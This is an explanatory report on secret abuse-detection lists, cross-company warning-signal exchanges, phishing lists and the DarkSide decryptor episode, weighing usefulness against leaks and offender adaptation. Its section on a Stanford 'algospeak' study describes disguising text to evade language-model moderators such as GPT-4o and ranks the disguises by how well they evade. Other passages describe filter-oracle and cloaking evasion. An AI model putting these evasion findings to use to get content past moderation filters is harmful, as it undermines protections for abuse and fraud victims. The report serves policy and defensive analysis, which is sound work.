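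The other two lists would do different damage if they leaked. A blocked link leads straight to illegal material, but not for long. IWF checks its links every day and removes any that no longer work. The list included 260,699 different links during 2025 but held 6,923 on an average day, so a link stayed on it for about ten days on average (6,923 ÷ 260,699 × 365). A hash is the least dangerous, because nobody can turn it back into the image and it does not contain the image's location. Hashing would protect keywords much less well, since a computer can quickly hash every word in a dictionary and look for matches.

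### How access widens

Software vendors can extend the use of the lists beyond IWF's members. Hive sells tools that check text and images for other companies. Its *Protecting Children’s Online Safety with Internet Watch Foundation* (2025) announced that IWF's keywords and links would become part of Hive's standard text checker for all customers, at no extra cost. A customer sends in text and finds out whether it matched, so a small company with no child safety staff can benefit from IWF's work without joining. But because Hive chooses its own customers, IWF no longer chooses everyone who can learn something about the lists.

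Hive restricts hashes more tightly than keywords. Hive's *CSAM Detection* (CSAM stands for "child sexual abuse material") describes IWF's hashes as available to IWF members. If Hive's only aim were to limit the damage from a leak, it would restrict the keywords more tightly, so the arrangement probably has more to do with licensing than with risk.

The main alternative to IWF's keyword list is a hub run by Thorn, an American non-profit that develops child safety technology, and the Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies. World Childhood Foundation's *TC Keyword Hub* (2021) describes it as a way for companies to share the search terms that people use to look for abuse material. Thorn's *Trust and Safety Resources* offers more than 37,000 terms in several languages, free to companies that apply. That is about seven times the size of IWF's list in 2020, though some of the difference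 may come from the same idea appearing in several languages. A bigger list is not necessarily better, because extra terms catch more offenders but also flag more innocent messages.

Companies add to these collections as well as using them. Tech Coalition's *TC Transparency Report 2021* found that 92% of its members had contributed hashes or keywords to at least one shared collection. Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* found that, of the 57 members that answered its survey, 22 were checking content against IWF's data and 18 kept hash or keyword lists of their own. The coalition runs a separate exchange for signals about suspicious accounts.

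| List | Size | What one entry gives a reader | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWF keywords | 5,247 in December 2020 | A search term, until offenders drop it | IWF members, and Hive's customers through its text checker |
| IWF links | 6,923 on an average day in 2025 | An address, for about ten days | IWF members, and Hive's customers through its text checker |
| IWF hashes | 3,224,085 | Very little on its own | IWF members, law enforcement, some smaller platforms |
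| Thorn and Tech Coalition keyword hub | Over 37,000 | A search term, until offenders drop it | Companies that apply |

Each additional company that holds a list makes a leak more likely. Suppose that each of 200 companies has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking its copy in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 18%. If each company's chance is one in 100, the chance of at least one leak rises to about 87%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a licence that works for ten careful companies may not work for hundreds.

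Licence terms can reduce the risk. Thorn sets strict terms for a related tool, a model that detects abuse material. Recipients may not pass the tool on, may give access only to staff who need it, must report any breach, and must take reasonable steps to recover anything stolen. The last condition makes sense for software but would do little for a list of words, because the thief could already have read it.

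Hash lists can be shared more widely at lower risk, and their distribution is growing. In April 2025 IWF began giving smaller platforms free access to its hashes, which then numbered 2,883,015, through a tool called Image Intercept, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *The Internet Watch Foundation reports record levels of child sexual abuse webpages* (2025). UK rules require all file-storage and file-sharing services, whatever their size, to match hashes of known abuse images, according to IWF's *Online Safety Act*. In May 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, extended its recommendations to intimate images shared without consent, according to its *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026). IWF also lets safety companies compute their own kinds of hash from its images in a secure environment, so the images never leave its control.

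### Being understood and being detected

Offenders who suspect that a filter detects their words can disguise them, but disguised words are also harder for other people to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, a study published by Stanford researchers in May 2026, tries to measure this trade-off. To avoid working with abuse material, the researchers wrote 20 sentences containing false claims about COVID-19 and confirmed that OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each as misinformation. GPT-4o then chose the six words in each sentence that most influenced its classification, and a researcher altered them step by step, starting with the most influential.

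The team did this at five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of the words in a sentence, using seven strategies from earlier research, such as misspelling and abbreviation. This produced 700 items (20 × 5 × 7). Seven language models then judged whether each item contained misinformation, and separately tried to restore the original words. The study used the restoration task as a proxy for human understanding, since no people took part.

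The researchers express the sender's aim as a product:

reach = share of readers who understand × (1 − chance of detection)

Suppose that everyone understands an undisguised message but a filter catches it 95% of the time. Its reach, meaning the share of readers who both receive and understand it, is 0.05. With moderate disguise, perhaps 70% of readers understand the message and the filter catches half, so reach rises to 0.35. With heavy disguise, only 10% understand it and the filter catches 10%, so reach falls to 0.09. The study calls the point where most readers lose the meaning the Majority Understandable Modulation. Beyond it, more disguise still helps messages get past the filter, but few readers understand them.

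The results mostly fit this picture. As disguise increased, detection fell for nearly every combination of model and strategy, and understanding fell for about two-thirds of them. Familiar tricks, such as replacing letters with numbers, did little to prevent detection. Even at the highest level of disguise, the smaller GPT-4o-mini flagged over 80% of sentences altered that way. The most evasive strategy got half of the sentences past GPT-4o-mini with an average of 2.7 altered words, but after one such alteration the model restored the original only 40% of the time. Most strangers would therefore stop understanding a sender who relied on this strategy before the messages got past the filter.

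A group with a shared vocabulary can disguise its language further, because its members already know what the words mean. IWF's analysts face this situation. No model can work out from the spelling of an ordinary word that a few hundred people use it for something else, so somebody has to learn it from their conversations. The trade-off still limits a group that wants newcomers, because they must be able to learn the words, which means an analyst can too.

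The study is weaker evidence about offenders than about models. It used 20 original sentences on one subject, all in English, and restoring a word is only a rough test of understanding a message. People who know the context might do much better than the models did.

### What the Stanford team withheld and what it printed

To make misuse less likely, the team left out specific instructions for evasion and shares its full data, prompts and code only with vetted researchers who have a documented safety purpose.

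But the paper itself includes tables showing, for each strategy and model, roughly how many altered words it takes for half of the sentences to escape detection. It also prints one sentence at all five levels of disguise. Someone trying to evade a filter could apply the ranking of strategies to any subject, and would have little use for the 700 sentences about COVID-19 that the redaction removed.

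There is a good argument for publishing the ranking anyway. Moderation teams need it to decide which kinds of disguise to test first, and many of them would never apply for access. Offenders probably gain little from it, because they can post messages on a real platform and see which ones stay up. The ranking also comes from tests of particular models, several of them small or old, on a subject unlike most abuse.

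The case for withholding the data is less convincing. Anyone could make a similar set from the description in the paper, since the original took only 20 sentences and one person's editing. The restriction also prevents readers without access from checking which figures are right where the paper is inconsistent. According to the text, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, but the paper's table adds up to 45. For the most evasive strategy, the number of altered words needed to fool GPT-4o-mini is 2.7 in one table and 3.7 in another. Neither discrepancy changes the overall pattern.

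The team could instead have published the scoring code and the items that used letter swaps and similar tricks, which most models still catch, while keeping the items that evaded detection restricted. Outsiders could then have checked the method at almost no risk.

### How a filter can reveal its own list

A secret list can also leak through the systems that use it. In June 2004 BT, one of the UK's largest internet providers, began running a filter called Cleanfeed to stop its customers from reaching pages on the IWF's list. The engineers knew the list was dangerous, and the filter stored it in scrambled form, presumably as hashes, so that people with access to the machine could not read it.

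In *Failures in a Hybrid Content Blocking System* (2005), Clayton showed that, despite the scrambling, a BT customer could use the filter to compile a list of the illegal websites it blocked. Clayton, who later co-founded the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, called this result undesirable and unexpected, and argued that governments should consider it before encouraging this method of blocking.

Any system that acts on a secret list has to treat listed items differently, so anyone who can observe the difference learns something about what is listed. Hashing protects the stored copy of the list but doesn't hide the system's behaviour. Cleanfeed was built to keep people away from illegal sites, but it could have been used to find them.

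Clayton tested a working system, so his evidence is stronger than a warning, but it does not show that offenders ever did the same. It also describes one provider's design in 2005. The principle is still relevant to newer products, including text checkers that tell customers whether a message matched. Their vendors can reduce the leak by vetting customers, limiting and monitoring queries, and reporting a broad category instead of the matching term. Each measure makes the product slightly less useful to honest customers, who may want to know why it flagged a message.

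### Hiding removals in a larger change

A publisher can also reveal a sensitive list by deleting it from a public dataset. If the publisher removed only the harmful entries, anyone who has the old and new versions can recover the list by comparing them.

The research non-profit LAION faced this problem with LAION-5B, a public collection of about 5.8 billion links to captioned images, which companies used to train AI image generators. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset down immediately and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

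LAION (2024) cleaned its dataset without opening any of the suspect links. IWF and the Canadian Center for Child Protection supplied 16.2 million hashes of known images and links, and Thiel supplied some more. LAION compared these with hashes of its whole dataset, which it had computed in early 2023 to guard against tampering. It found 2,236 matches, including Thiel's 1,008 links.

LAION removed the 2,236 suspect links as part of a deletion of about 65 million, because deleting them alone would have revealed them to anyone who compared the old and new versions. Many people already had copies of the old dataset or collections derived from it, and LAION wanted them to clean these by making that comparison. Someone who picks a removed link at random has a chance of about one in 29,000 of picking a suspect one. LAION thinks that many of the suspect links no longer work. If only Thiel's 1,008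 still did, the chance of picking a working suspect link would be about one in 64,000.

About one link in 2.6 million was suspect in the original dataset, so suspect links are about 90 times more concentrated among the links that differ between the old and new versions. If LAION had deleted only the 2,236 suspect links, every link in the difference would have been suspect. The larger deletion therefore provides substantial protection, though less than leaving the old dataset untouched would have. Leaving it untouched was not a reasonable option, because the links would have stayed available to everyone.

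The protection depends on outsiders being unable to tell the 2,236 from the others. If public information let them rule out nine-tenths of the harmless links, the odds would rise to about one in 2,900. A publisher has to check for this before release because it cannot prevent the comparison afterwards. The hash lists also have to stay with organisations that have a good reason to hold them.

Releasing more than one version of a dataset can also weaken the protection. LAION released two cleaned versions at once. The stricter one leaves out about 176 million links, so a link missing from it has only a one in 79,000 chance of being suspect. But anyone can compare the original with the other version, which leaves out fewer links, so the protection is only as strong as the smaller deletion. If LAION found ten more suspect links next year and removed only those, comparing the new version with the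 previous one would expose all ten. IOM faces a similar problem each time it updates its synthetic records.

Hiding the removals does not undo the original publication, because people who kept the old dataset still have the links and models trained on it still exist. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the cleaning but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". One of them, an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, remained on Hugging Face until the day before LAION's announcement.

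LAION also complained about how Stanford disclosed the problem. It first heard of the findings from Bloomberg, one day before Thiel's report came out, and believes Stanford had known for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because earlier private notice would have let LAION take the dataset down before the publicity drew attention to it.

### Errors that outsiders cannot check

Thiel could find the links because LAION-5B was public. LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them and report problems. Nobody outside the organisations involved can examine IWF's lists or the keyword hub in the same way.

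The harm from a wrong match depends on what the list is used for. LAION could not say how many of its 2,236 matches were abuse images, because it did not look at any of them. This mattered little, since a wrong match removed only one harmless link from a collection of billions. LAION did inspect a different set of 399 links, which Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information. It could not confirm this for many of them, but removed them all as a precaution.

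A wrong entry in a keyword list can hide a legitimate search result, delete an innocent message or lead a moderator to suspect someone of a serious crime. Suppose a games company scans a million chat messages a day, of which ten concern abuse material. If a list catches eight of the ten but also flags one innocent message in every 1,000, moderators receive about 1,008 messages a day, only eight of which concern abuse material. Requiring two listed words together might reduce the false alarms to ten a day but catch only five of the ten.

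IWF's analysts check every term, and Sophos reports that IWF adds a term only if it appears in several places, partly to avoid censoring harmless phrases. But IWF describes the check as making sure that terms return criminal content, which shows whether offenders use a word but not how often other people do. A term that refers to abuse in one language may also mean something entirely different in another. Hive advises its customers to test whether the keywords suit their purposes, which leaves each company to discover the false alarms for itself.

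IWF says that its list of blocked links uses exact addresses so that it never blocks a legitimate website by mistake. Clayton agreed that blocking by exact address is very accurate, provided the list is correct. *Internet Watch Foundation*, by the British digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, calls the list a blacklist that internet providers use to censor their services. A critic who suspects that IWF has listed a page wrongly cannot safely check, because opening the page could be a crime if it turns out to be illegal.

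Clayton had run into the same obstacle with Cleanfeed, because testing whether people could get around it would have meant trying to fetch illegal images. A harmless test page on IWF's list would have solved the problem, but Clayton was refused permission to add one. Clayton noted that, as a result, the only people experimenting on the filter would be those who supplied or wanted the material, and they were unlikely to report what they found. The refusal is hard to justify, because a harmless entry would have revealed nothing to offenders about the other entries.

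LAION also suggests opening up hash lists by mixing the real hashes with a vast number of irrelevant ones before sharing them. This could work for cleaning datasets, where deleting some harmless images does almost no harm. It would not suit a platform that reports its users to the police, unless someone who held the real list confirmed each match first.

Keeping the keywords secret seems justified, since each one could help an offender straight away. But without revealing any of them, IWF could publish the number of keywords in each language, how often it removes one, and how many flagged messages in a sample from its members turn out to be innocent. It could also let an independent auditor test the list against ordinary conversations.

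Better figures are also needed to show whether the lists work. In September 2004 a US court struck down a Pennsylvania law that required providers to block websites with abuse images. According to Clayton, one problem was that nobody had given the court evidence that blocking reduced child abuse. Evidence from search engines is more encouraging. The Tech Coalition reports that Google, drawing on research at the University of Kent, now shows warnings and links to support services when people search for abuse material, and that this measurably reduced harmful searches. The Tech Coalition gives no figures, and the result supports recognising such searches rather than any particular list.

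There is also no measurement of what secrecy achieves. IWF's staff describe an "arms race" in which offenders constantly change their language to avoid detection, but offenders may be reacting to police, to blocked searches or to one another. IWF could use its own records to compare how quickly terms fall out of use after it lists them with how quickly similar terms do so while awaiting approval. If the listed terms disappeared much faster, offenders would probably be learning what is on the list from how members' services respond.

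## Warning signals that companies share with one another

The IWF, a charity, sends all its members the same lists, and its analysts check every entry. Companies also warn one another directly through signal exchanges, which are shared databases where members add what they find. A signal is information that points to abuse, such as an account name, phone number, link or payment address.

### One phone number, from bank to phone company

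Suppose a caller posing as a bank's fraud team persuades a customer in Toronto to transfer $3,000. After she reports it, the bank's investigators confirm the fraud and upload the caller's number to an exchange, with the date and a label such as "bank impersonation". They leave out the customer's name because it isn't needed to find the caller.

A phone company in the exchange looks up the number in its own records. The line is ten days old, has called 900 people and was opened with the same identity document as four other lines. The company suspends all five under its terms of service, reports what it did and uploads the other four numbers. Banks can then look for accounts that list any of the five numbers as a contact.

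The phone company has to check the number because scammers can make a false one appear on a victim's screen. If the number belonged to a dentist, the records would show an old line that never called the victim, and the company should leave it alone. The bank saw the payment and the phone company saw the calls, so neither could have found the other four lines by itself.

### Lantern

Lantern is the Tech Coalition's exchange for signals about online child sexual exploitation. It launched in 2023 and runs on ThreatExchange, a data-sharing platform that Meta developed. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, it had 31 members at the end of that year, of which 28 were technology companies and three were financial institutions. Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025.

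| Type of signal | Number in 2025 | Share | How a recipient can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 574,702 | 58% | Find users who posted the link |
| Hashes | 369,230 | 38% | Find copies of a known file |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 | 3% | Find similar messages or requests |
| Account information | 6,941 | Under 1% | Look for the same person |

Account information is the smallest category, but it most resembles the phone number in the example because it can lead to a person. The Tech Coalition says members are sharing less of it than before. The coalition wants members to upload several details about each offender, since someone who changes a username may keep the same email address.

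To join Lantern, a company must show that it has trained staff to investigate signals and must sign a legal agreement with the other members. A member may upload a signal only after a person has reviewed it, and only if it relates to a breach of the member's rules on child sexual exploitation. Each signal needs at least one standard label. Recipients must then investigate for themselves and may act only if they find a breach of their own rules.

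In one case, Meta was helping police investigate a man who was sharing abuse material and apparently paying for access to children. Meta uploaded signals to Lantern, and the payments company Block used them to find 18 connected accounts on its Cash App service. Block closed the accounts and reported them to the authorities. The Tech Coalition says Block would have struggled to recognise the payments as child exploitation without Meta's information. Police later confirmed that what Meta shared contributed to an investigation that led to several arrests. The Tech Coalition chose this case to promote its programme, but the police confirmation makes it better evidence than a company's own claim.

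Members reported acting against about 31,500 accounts, 27,646 links and 17,778 pieces of content in 2025. For 2024, Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gave 102,082 accounts, 135,077 links and 7,048 pieces of abuse material. Action against accounts fell by 69% and against links by 80%, even though the number of signals rose. Outsiders can't tell whether the signals became less useful, because reporting is voluntary, only 26 companies supplied figures for 2025, and companies keep changing how they count.

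The totals exclude action by the company that uploaded the signal, but they may include accounts that the recipient would soon have found anyway. The Tech Coalition plans to record how often a signal matches something the recipient had already dealt with, which would better show what Lantern adds.

Most members use Lantern by hand. In 2025, 22 used its web interface and five had connected their own software to it. Spending one minute on each signal would take about 16,400 hours, which is roughly a year of full-time work for nine people. Small companies without automatic matching probably have to ignore most of the links and hashes.

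The Tech Coalition says that some signals have stopped working because offenders changed their methods, but it does not attribute this to anything Lantern published. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that openness about the programme could help offenders manipulate it. BSR suggested publishing some findings and giving others only to selected outsiders.

### Exchanges against fraud

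The largest fraud exchange is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google founded with the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) and the DNS Research Federation. According to GASA, it officially launched in January 2025 and focused at first on links and network addresses. GASA's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange* reported that the database had grown from 50 million to 135 million signals in three months. It later passed 220 million, from 29 data providers (GASA, *Internet’s Top Scambaiter Kitboga Joins Global Signal Exchange*). Singapore's government technology agency became the first government member in September 2025 (GovTech Singapore, *First government agency to join the GSE*, 2025).

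Contributors choose which members receive their data, so a company can share a sensitive signal with one partner and withhold it from a competitor. The exchange combines other organisations' data and does not detect scams itself, so its size is weak evidence of quality. Its 220 million signals could include many duplicates and dead links, and nobody could review that many by hand.

Canada's Cross-Sector Anti-Fraud Exchange (CSAFE) is much narrower. It launched on 14 October 2026 with three phone companies (Bell, Rogers and Telus) and six financial institutions (Quintet, 2026, *Rogers, Bell and Telus Team Up With Canada’s Banks to Fight Scams*). EnStream, a joint venture of the three phone companies, built it after a pilot between Rogers and the bank CIBC. Members share only confirmed fraud cases and use them to improve their own checks on account openings, identity and payments. Waiting for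 confirmation should reduce false accusations, but it gives a scammer more time to use the same number elsewhere.

British phone companies and banks avoid that delay by sharing information during the scam. Their system, Scam Signal, uses live mobile network data to help a bank judge whether a scammer is influencing a customer's payment. GSMA's *Scam Signal*, from the mobile operators' trade association, reports that the system improved detection by up to 40%, with three false alarms for every real scam. "Up to" probably means the best result at any bank. That false alarm rate would be unacceptable for closing accounts, but it seems tolerable if the bank only delays the payment and asks a question.

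The US Threat Disruption Center, which the government announced in November 2026, connects companies with the police. Investigators use it to sort victims' complaints and map criminal networks, then pass intelligence to companies almost immediately. Companies can pause payments, take down websites or ban accounts under their own terms of service, while the government handles prosecutions and court-authorised seizures (Markovic, 2026, *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash*).

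TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, says the center has already moved to take down more than 1,600 scam websites and added more than 6,600 cryptocurrency addresses to a screening network (Greig, 2026, *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime*). These figures count actions rather than money saved. TRM Labs also has an interest in the project's success, because the government is paying it about $95 million (Patterson and Weiss, 2026, *Trump Administration Unveils Project to Combat Cybercrime*).

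| Exchange | Members | What they share | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lantern | 31 technology and financial companies | Links, hashes, keywords, account details | Recipients must find a breach of their own rules |
| Global Signal Exchange | More than 30 organisations in September 2025 | Mostly links and network addresses at first | Contributors choose who receives their data |
| CSAFE | Three phone companies, six financial institutions | Confirmed fraud cases | Members share no mere suspicions |
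| Threat Disruption Center | Government agencies and companies | Intelligence on scams and victims | Seizures need a court's approval |

Lantern's members must refuse signals from government agencies, whereas the US center exists partly to supply such signals. Police often know about a scam before a bank does, so their information could save victims money. But a company can freeze an account because of a police tip without a court examining the evidence.

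### The Traffic Light Protocol

Membership rules control who can enter an exchange, but a recipient also needs to know whether it may pass on a particular warning. Security teams often mark this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. Version 2.0, from 2022, has these labels:

| Label | Who may see the information |
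|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The bank in Toronto might mark a suspect's name RED in a call with one investigator at the phone company. It might mark the five phone numbers AMBER, so that the phone company could warn a business customer whose staff had received calls. It could mark a general description of the scam CLEAR, which would allow a newspaper to print it. A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows has to ask the source.

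The labels are simple to use, but they rely on trust. They do not encrypt anything, and a person who ignores one faces no penalty unless a contract or law imposes one. They also cover only who may see the information, not what recipients may do with it. A phone company could obey an AMBER label and still alert the scammer by disconnecting the number while police were tracing it. Some teams add a second set of colours, the Permissible Actions Protocol, to deal with this.

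### Public phishing lists and kits that hide from defenders

Some lists of phishing links have no access conditions. On PhishTank, which the security company OpenDNS started in 2006, volunteers submit suspicious links and vote on whether they are phishing. Anyone, including phishers, can read the results. Small companies can use the list without a contract, and researchers can test detectors on it.

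A phisher who finds a link on the list learns that it is time to move the site. This helps only a little, because the phisher could learn the same thing by opening the link in a browser that warns about known phishing sites. Knowing how defenders find and inspect the sites would help more, and phishers already collect information about that.

A phishing kit is a ready-made package of files for a fake website. In *Inside a Phisher's Mind* (2018), Adam Oest and colleagues examined more than 2,300 kits and found that they carry lists of network addresses and names belonging to security companies and other organisations that look for phishing. The site shows an error or a harmless page to visitors who match the list, and the fake login page to everyone else.

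*PhishFarm*, published in 2019 by the same group, tested whether hiding works. The researchers put 2,380 phishing sites of their own online, each with one of six filters modelled on real kits, and reported them to ten anti-phishing organisations. On average, simple filters made browsers more than 55% less likely to block a site. *CrawlPhish*, a later study by some of the same researchers, examined a different trick, in which code in the visitor's browser decides what to show. In a sample of 112,005 phishing sites, the share using this trick rose from 23% to 34% over 14 months.

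The lists of defenders' addresses in phishing kits are a documented reaction by offenders to defenders' visits, which leave addresses in a website's logs. The lists do not show that phishers learned the addresses from a publication. Kits also spread by copying. In a 2022 paper, Ettore Merlo and colleagues compared 20,871 kits and found that about 90% shared at least 90% of their code with another kit. One phisher's list can therefore reach many others.

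Publishers of phishing lists could release the links but keep secret the IP addresses they use to check them. Some defenders already check sites from ordinary home connections, which a phishing kit can't block without also blocking victims. A published list of those connections would help phishers far more than a list of their own sites.

### Coverage, overlap and delay

Security companies also sell or give away threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of signals such as malicious network addresses. Studies of these feeds are the best available evidence on how much shared signals miss, although they mostly concern hacking rather than scams.

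Feeds meant to cover the same threats have little in common. In *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2019), Vector Guo Li and colleagues compared 47 feeds of network addresses and eight of malware hashes. They found little overlap between feeds, and larger feeds were not necessarily better. In 2020, Xander Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading paid services and found that, even for 22 hacking groups that both companies claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4% of the signals overlapped on average.

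If two companies find a group's addresses independently, a company that finds 4% of them will also have about 4% of the other company's list. An overlap of 4% would then suggest that it misses about 96% of the addresses. Its true coverage may be better or worse, because the two companies have different customers and probably see different attacks. Either way, a bank that relies on one feed should expect to miss a lot, and combining feeds should help.

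Signals can also arrive late. When both paid services listed the same signal, one listed it about a month after the other on average. In another 2020 study, Harm Griffioen and colleagues examined 24 free feeds and found that most of the addresses had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them. They also found that blocking the listed addresses could cut off many innocent users, because one address can serve thousands of people.

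Phishing attacks end much sooner than that. *Sunrise to Sunset*, another 2020 study by Oest and colleagues, found that the average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Defenders detected it after about nine hours, and browser warnings peaked about seven hours later. On these averages, warnings were at their peak for only about the last five hours. An exchange that passed on a phishing link a day late would help investigators but protect hardly any victims.

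### People wrongly flagged on several services

The pressure to share quickly makes mistakes more likely, and one mistake can lead several companies to close a person's accounts. The Tech Coalition commissioned BSR to study this risk before Lantern's launch, when the programme had ten members. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) found that signals lose context when companies share them. If a company uploads signals from every conversation that contains a certain keyword, the recipients can't read the conversations to see what the word meant.

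The risk of false accusations is greatest for behaviour without a clear definition. Companies mostly agree on what counts as an abuse image but disagree about what counts as grooming, meaning an adult's attempts to win a child's trust in order to abuse them. BSR noted that people in some places have accused LGBTQ people of grooming merely for discussing sexuality or gender identity online. It considered LGBTQ people and sex workers among the groups most likely to face false accusations.

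Lantern's main protection is that each recipient must investigate separately. Suppose five companies receive a false signal about someone, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly believing it after investigating. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one bans the person is 41%, but the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. If the other four copy the first company's decision, the person has a 10% chance of losing all five accounts and otherwise loses none. BSR found that some members might act on signals without checking them, partly because they lack staff and partly because they fear legal trouble if they ignore a signal.

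Anyone who loses several accounts has to appeal to each company separately. Lantern requires its members to have an appeals process, but a successful appeal to one company does not bind the others. Only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it, but BSR warned that people may not be told that they were punished for something that happened on another service, so they may not know which company to ask. In the UK and the EU, people can generally ask a company for the personal data it holds about them and ask it to correct errors, although companies can refuse some requests that would interfere with preventing crime.

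Cifas, a British non-profit whose members share fraud records, gives people a clearer way to challenge a record. They can ask Cifas whether it holds one about them and dispute it with the company that filed it. If that fails, they can ask Cifas to review the case, and they can take a dispute with a bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against financial companies. But people still have to find out about the record themselves, often after a bank has refused to open an account.

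A wrong entry in a financial exchange can be especially damaging, because people need a bank account to receive wages or pay rent. CSAFE's rule is that members share only confirmed cases, but a bank can correctly confirm that an account was fraudulent when the name on it belongs to a victim of identity theft. Unless the exchange records that person as a victim, other banks might treat them as the suspect.

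Sharing data about minors is a difficult issue for Lantern. BSR advised against it unless evidence showed that it was necessary, and in 2023 the Tech Coalition allowed only hashes of abuse images. In 2025 the Tech Coalition introduced a procedure for signals about minors who are the main offenders, which requires extra checks and limits sharing to the company directly concerned. One case in its report supports the change. Meta reported a 13-year-old in Brazil who appeared to be abusing a younger sibling, and police stepped in to protect the infant. Meta's signals also helped other companies find related accounts, but Meta's report to the authorities brought in the police, so the case is weaker evidence for sharing a child's details with other companies.

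When Lantern launched, the Tech Coalition said it had adopted nine of BSR's 19 recommendations and was pursuing or investigating the other ten. It promised to explore outside audits and access for researchers, but its 2025 report mentions neither. The report also omits how many people appealed and how many signals turned out to be wrong. Members deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, some of which may have reached the end of their permitted storage time. The Tech Coalition keeps only the date and type of each deleted signal, so it cannot work out how many were mistakes. Asking members to choose a reason when they delete a signal would fix this without keeping personal data. Lantern could also send each correction to every company that had acted on the signal, so that the person concerned would not have to find them all.

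## How the DarkSide gang reacted to a published decryption tool

Members of private exchanges worry that offenders would adapt to a public list, but they rarely see this happen. The ransomware gang DarkSide adapted openly the day after a security company published a decryption tool against it. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them.

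### From quiet help to a public announcement

DarkSide appeared in August 2020. In November it began supplying its ransomware to partners, who carried out the attacks and kept 75% to 90% of each ransom. ProPublica's *The Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Hackers Had a Secret Weapon* reports that the gang had previously used a different key for each victim. After the change, it used the same key for many victims, probably because of a mistake in the system that produced the software for partners.

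Michael Gillespie was helping a victim who had paid the ransom but found the gang's unlocking program too slow. Fabian Wosar of the security company Emsisoft extracted the key from that program, and the two researchers discovered that the key also opened other victims' files. Emsisoft's *Hitting the BlackMatter gang where it hurts* dates the discovery to 12 December.

Gillespie and Wosar belong to the Ransomware Hunting Team, a group of about a dozen volunteers. They kept the discovery quiet, and a teammate, Sarah White, asked companies that handle cyberattacks to send any DarkSide victims to the team. The gang mostly took Christmas off, so the researchers expected to help dozens of victims when attacks resumed.

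On 11 January 2021 Bitdefender, a Romanian antivirus company that did not know about their work, announced a free decryption tool that anyone could download. The next day DarkSide wrote that it had fixed the problem, which it said had affected about 40% of its keys, and that "new companies have nothing to hope for". It gave Bitdefender "special thanks" for helping. According to SC Media's *DarkSide decryptor unlocks systems without ransom payment*, the gang expected only two or three companies to benefit and promised to compensate partners who lost money.

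The record of DarkSide's reaction is unusually clear because the gang named the publication and described what it changed. The gang had a reason to exaggerate, since its partners needed reassurance, but Emsisoft also dates the repair to 12 January. The gang underestimated how many victims would benefit. Bitdefender told ProPublica that it had directly supported more than a dozen victims and believed many others had used the tool without its help.

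Nobody knows how much the announcement sped up the repair. Wosar and Gillespie accept that the gang might soon have noticed the fault anyway, for example by reading a victim's emails about it.

In May 2021 DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down and paid $4.4 million. ProPublica suggests that Colonial might have recovered its files without paying if Bitdefender had not announced its tool. The announcement did not cause the attack, because the fault had never kept the gang out of anyone's network. The fault could have helped Colonial only if it had gone unfixed for another four months and affected Colonial's files, and if the company had heard about the team before paying.

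### Bitdefender's defence

Bitdefender (2021) argued that nobody can find all the victims privately, because most never disclose an attack. In a separate note, Bitdefender described a company with 100 employees and a part-time IT worker who would not know that a quiet group of researchers could help. It cited a survey in which the average organisation hit by ransomware had 234 employees. Discreet help would therefore go mainly to large companies with security teams and to victims whose attacks became public.

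Bitdefender also doubted that secrecy would last. It said gangs regularly change their keys and methods because they know researchers are pursuing them. Bogdan Botezatu, its director of threat research, told ProPublica that criminals would learn about an unannounced tool by posing as victims. An announcement would at least disrupt the gang for a time. John Bambenek, an outside security consultant, made a similar point to SC Media, saying that the gang has to stop and work out how the researchers got the keys.

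Bitdefender said its tools had saved victims more than $100 million in ransoms over the years. It compared them to a vaccine that helps people affected by the current variant of a virus, even though the virus will probably mutate.

The argument about reach is strong, and Emsisoft later had trouble finding victims of another gang. The argument that gangs change their keys anyway is weaker in this case, since DarkSide's mistake was reusing the same key. The vaccine comparison also leaves out the main objection, that a gang, unlike a virus, can read the announcement.

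Wosar also objected that early ransomware developers often could not work out how researchers had beaten them, but modern gangs employ people who can take a published tool apart and fix the flaw in their ransomware within a day. He also found that Bitdefender's tool damaged some of the files it unlocked. Botezatu replied that Bitdefender had tested the tool exhaustively.

The amount of detail published can matter too. In 2014 Wosar quietly used a fault in the CryptoDefense ransomware to clean at least 350 computers. The developer noticed that victims were recovering their files but did not know how. Then the antivirus company Symantec published a blog post about the fault, and within 24 hours the attackers were spreading a corrected version. White wrote that the post contained enough information for the developer to find the mistake. A downloadable tool reveals less than a written explanation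 of the fault, but skilled programmers can still work out the fault from the tool.

### BlackMatter and Zeppelin

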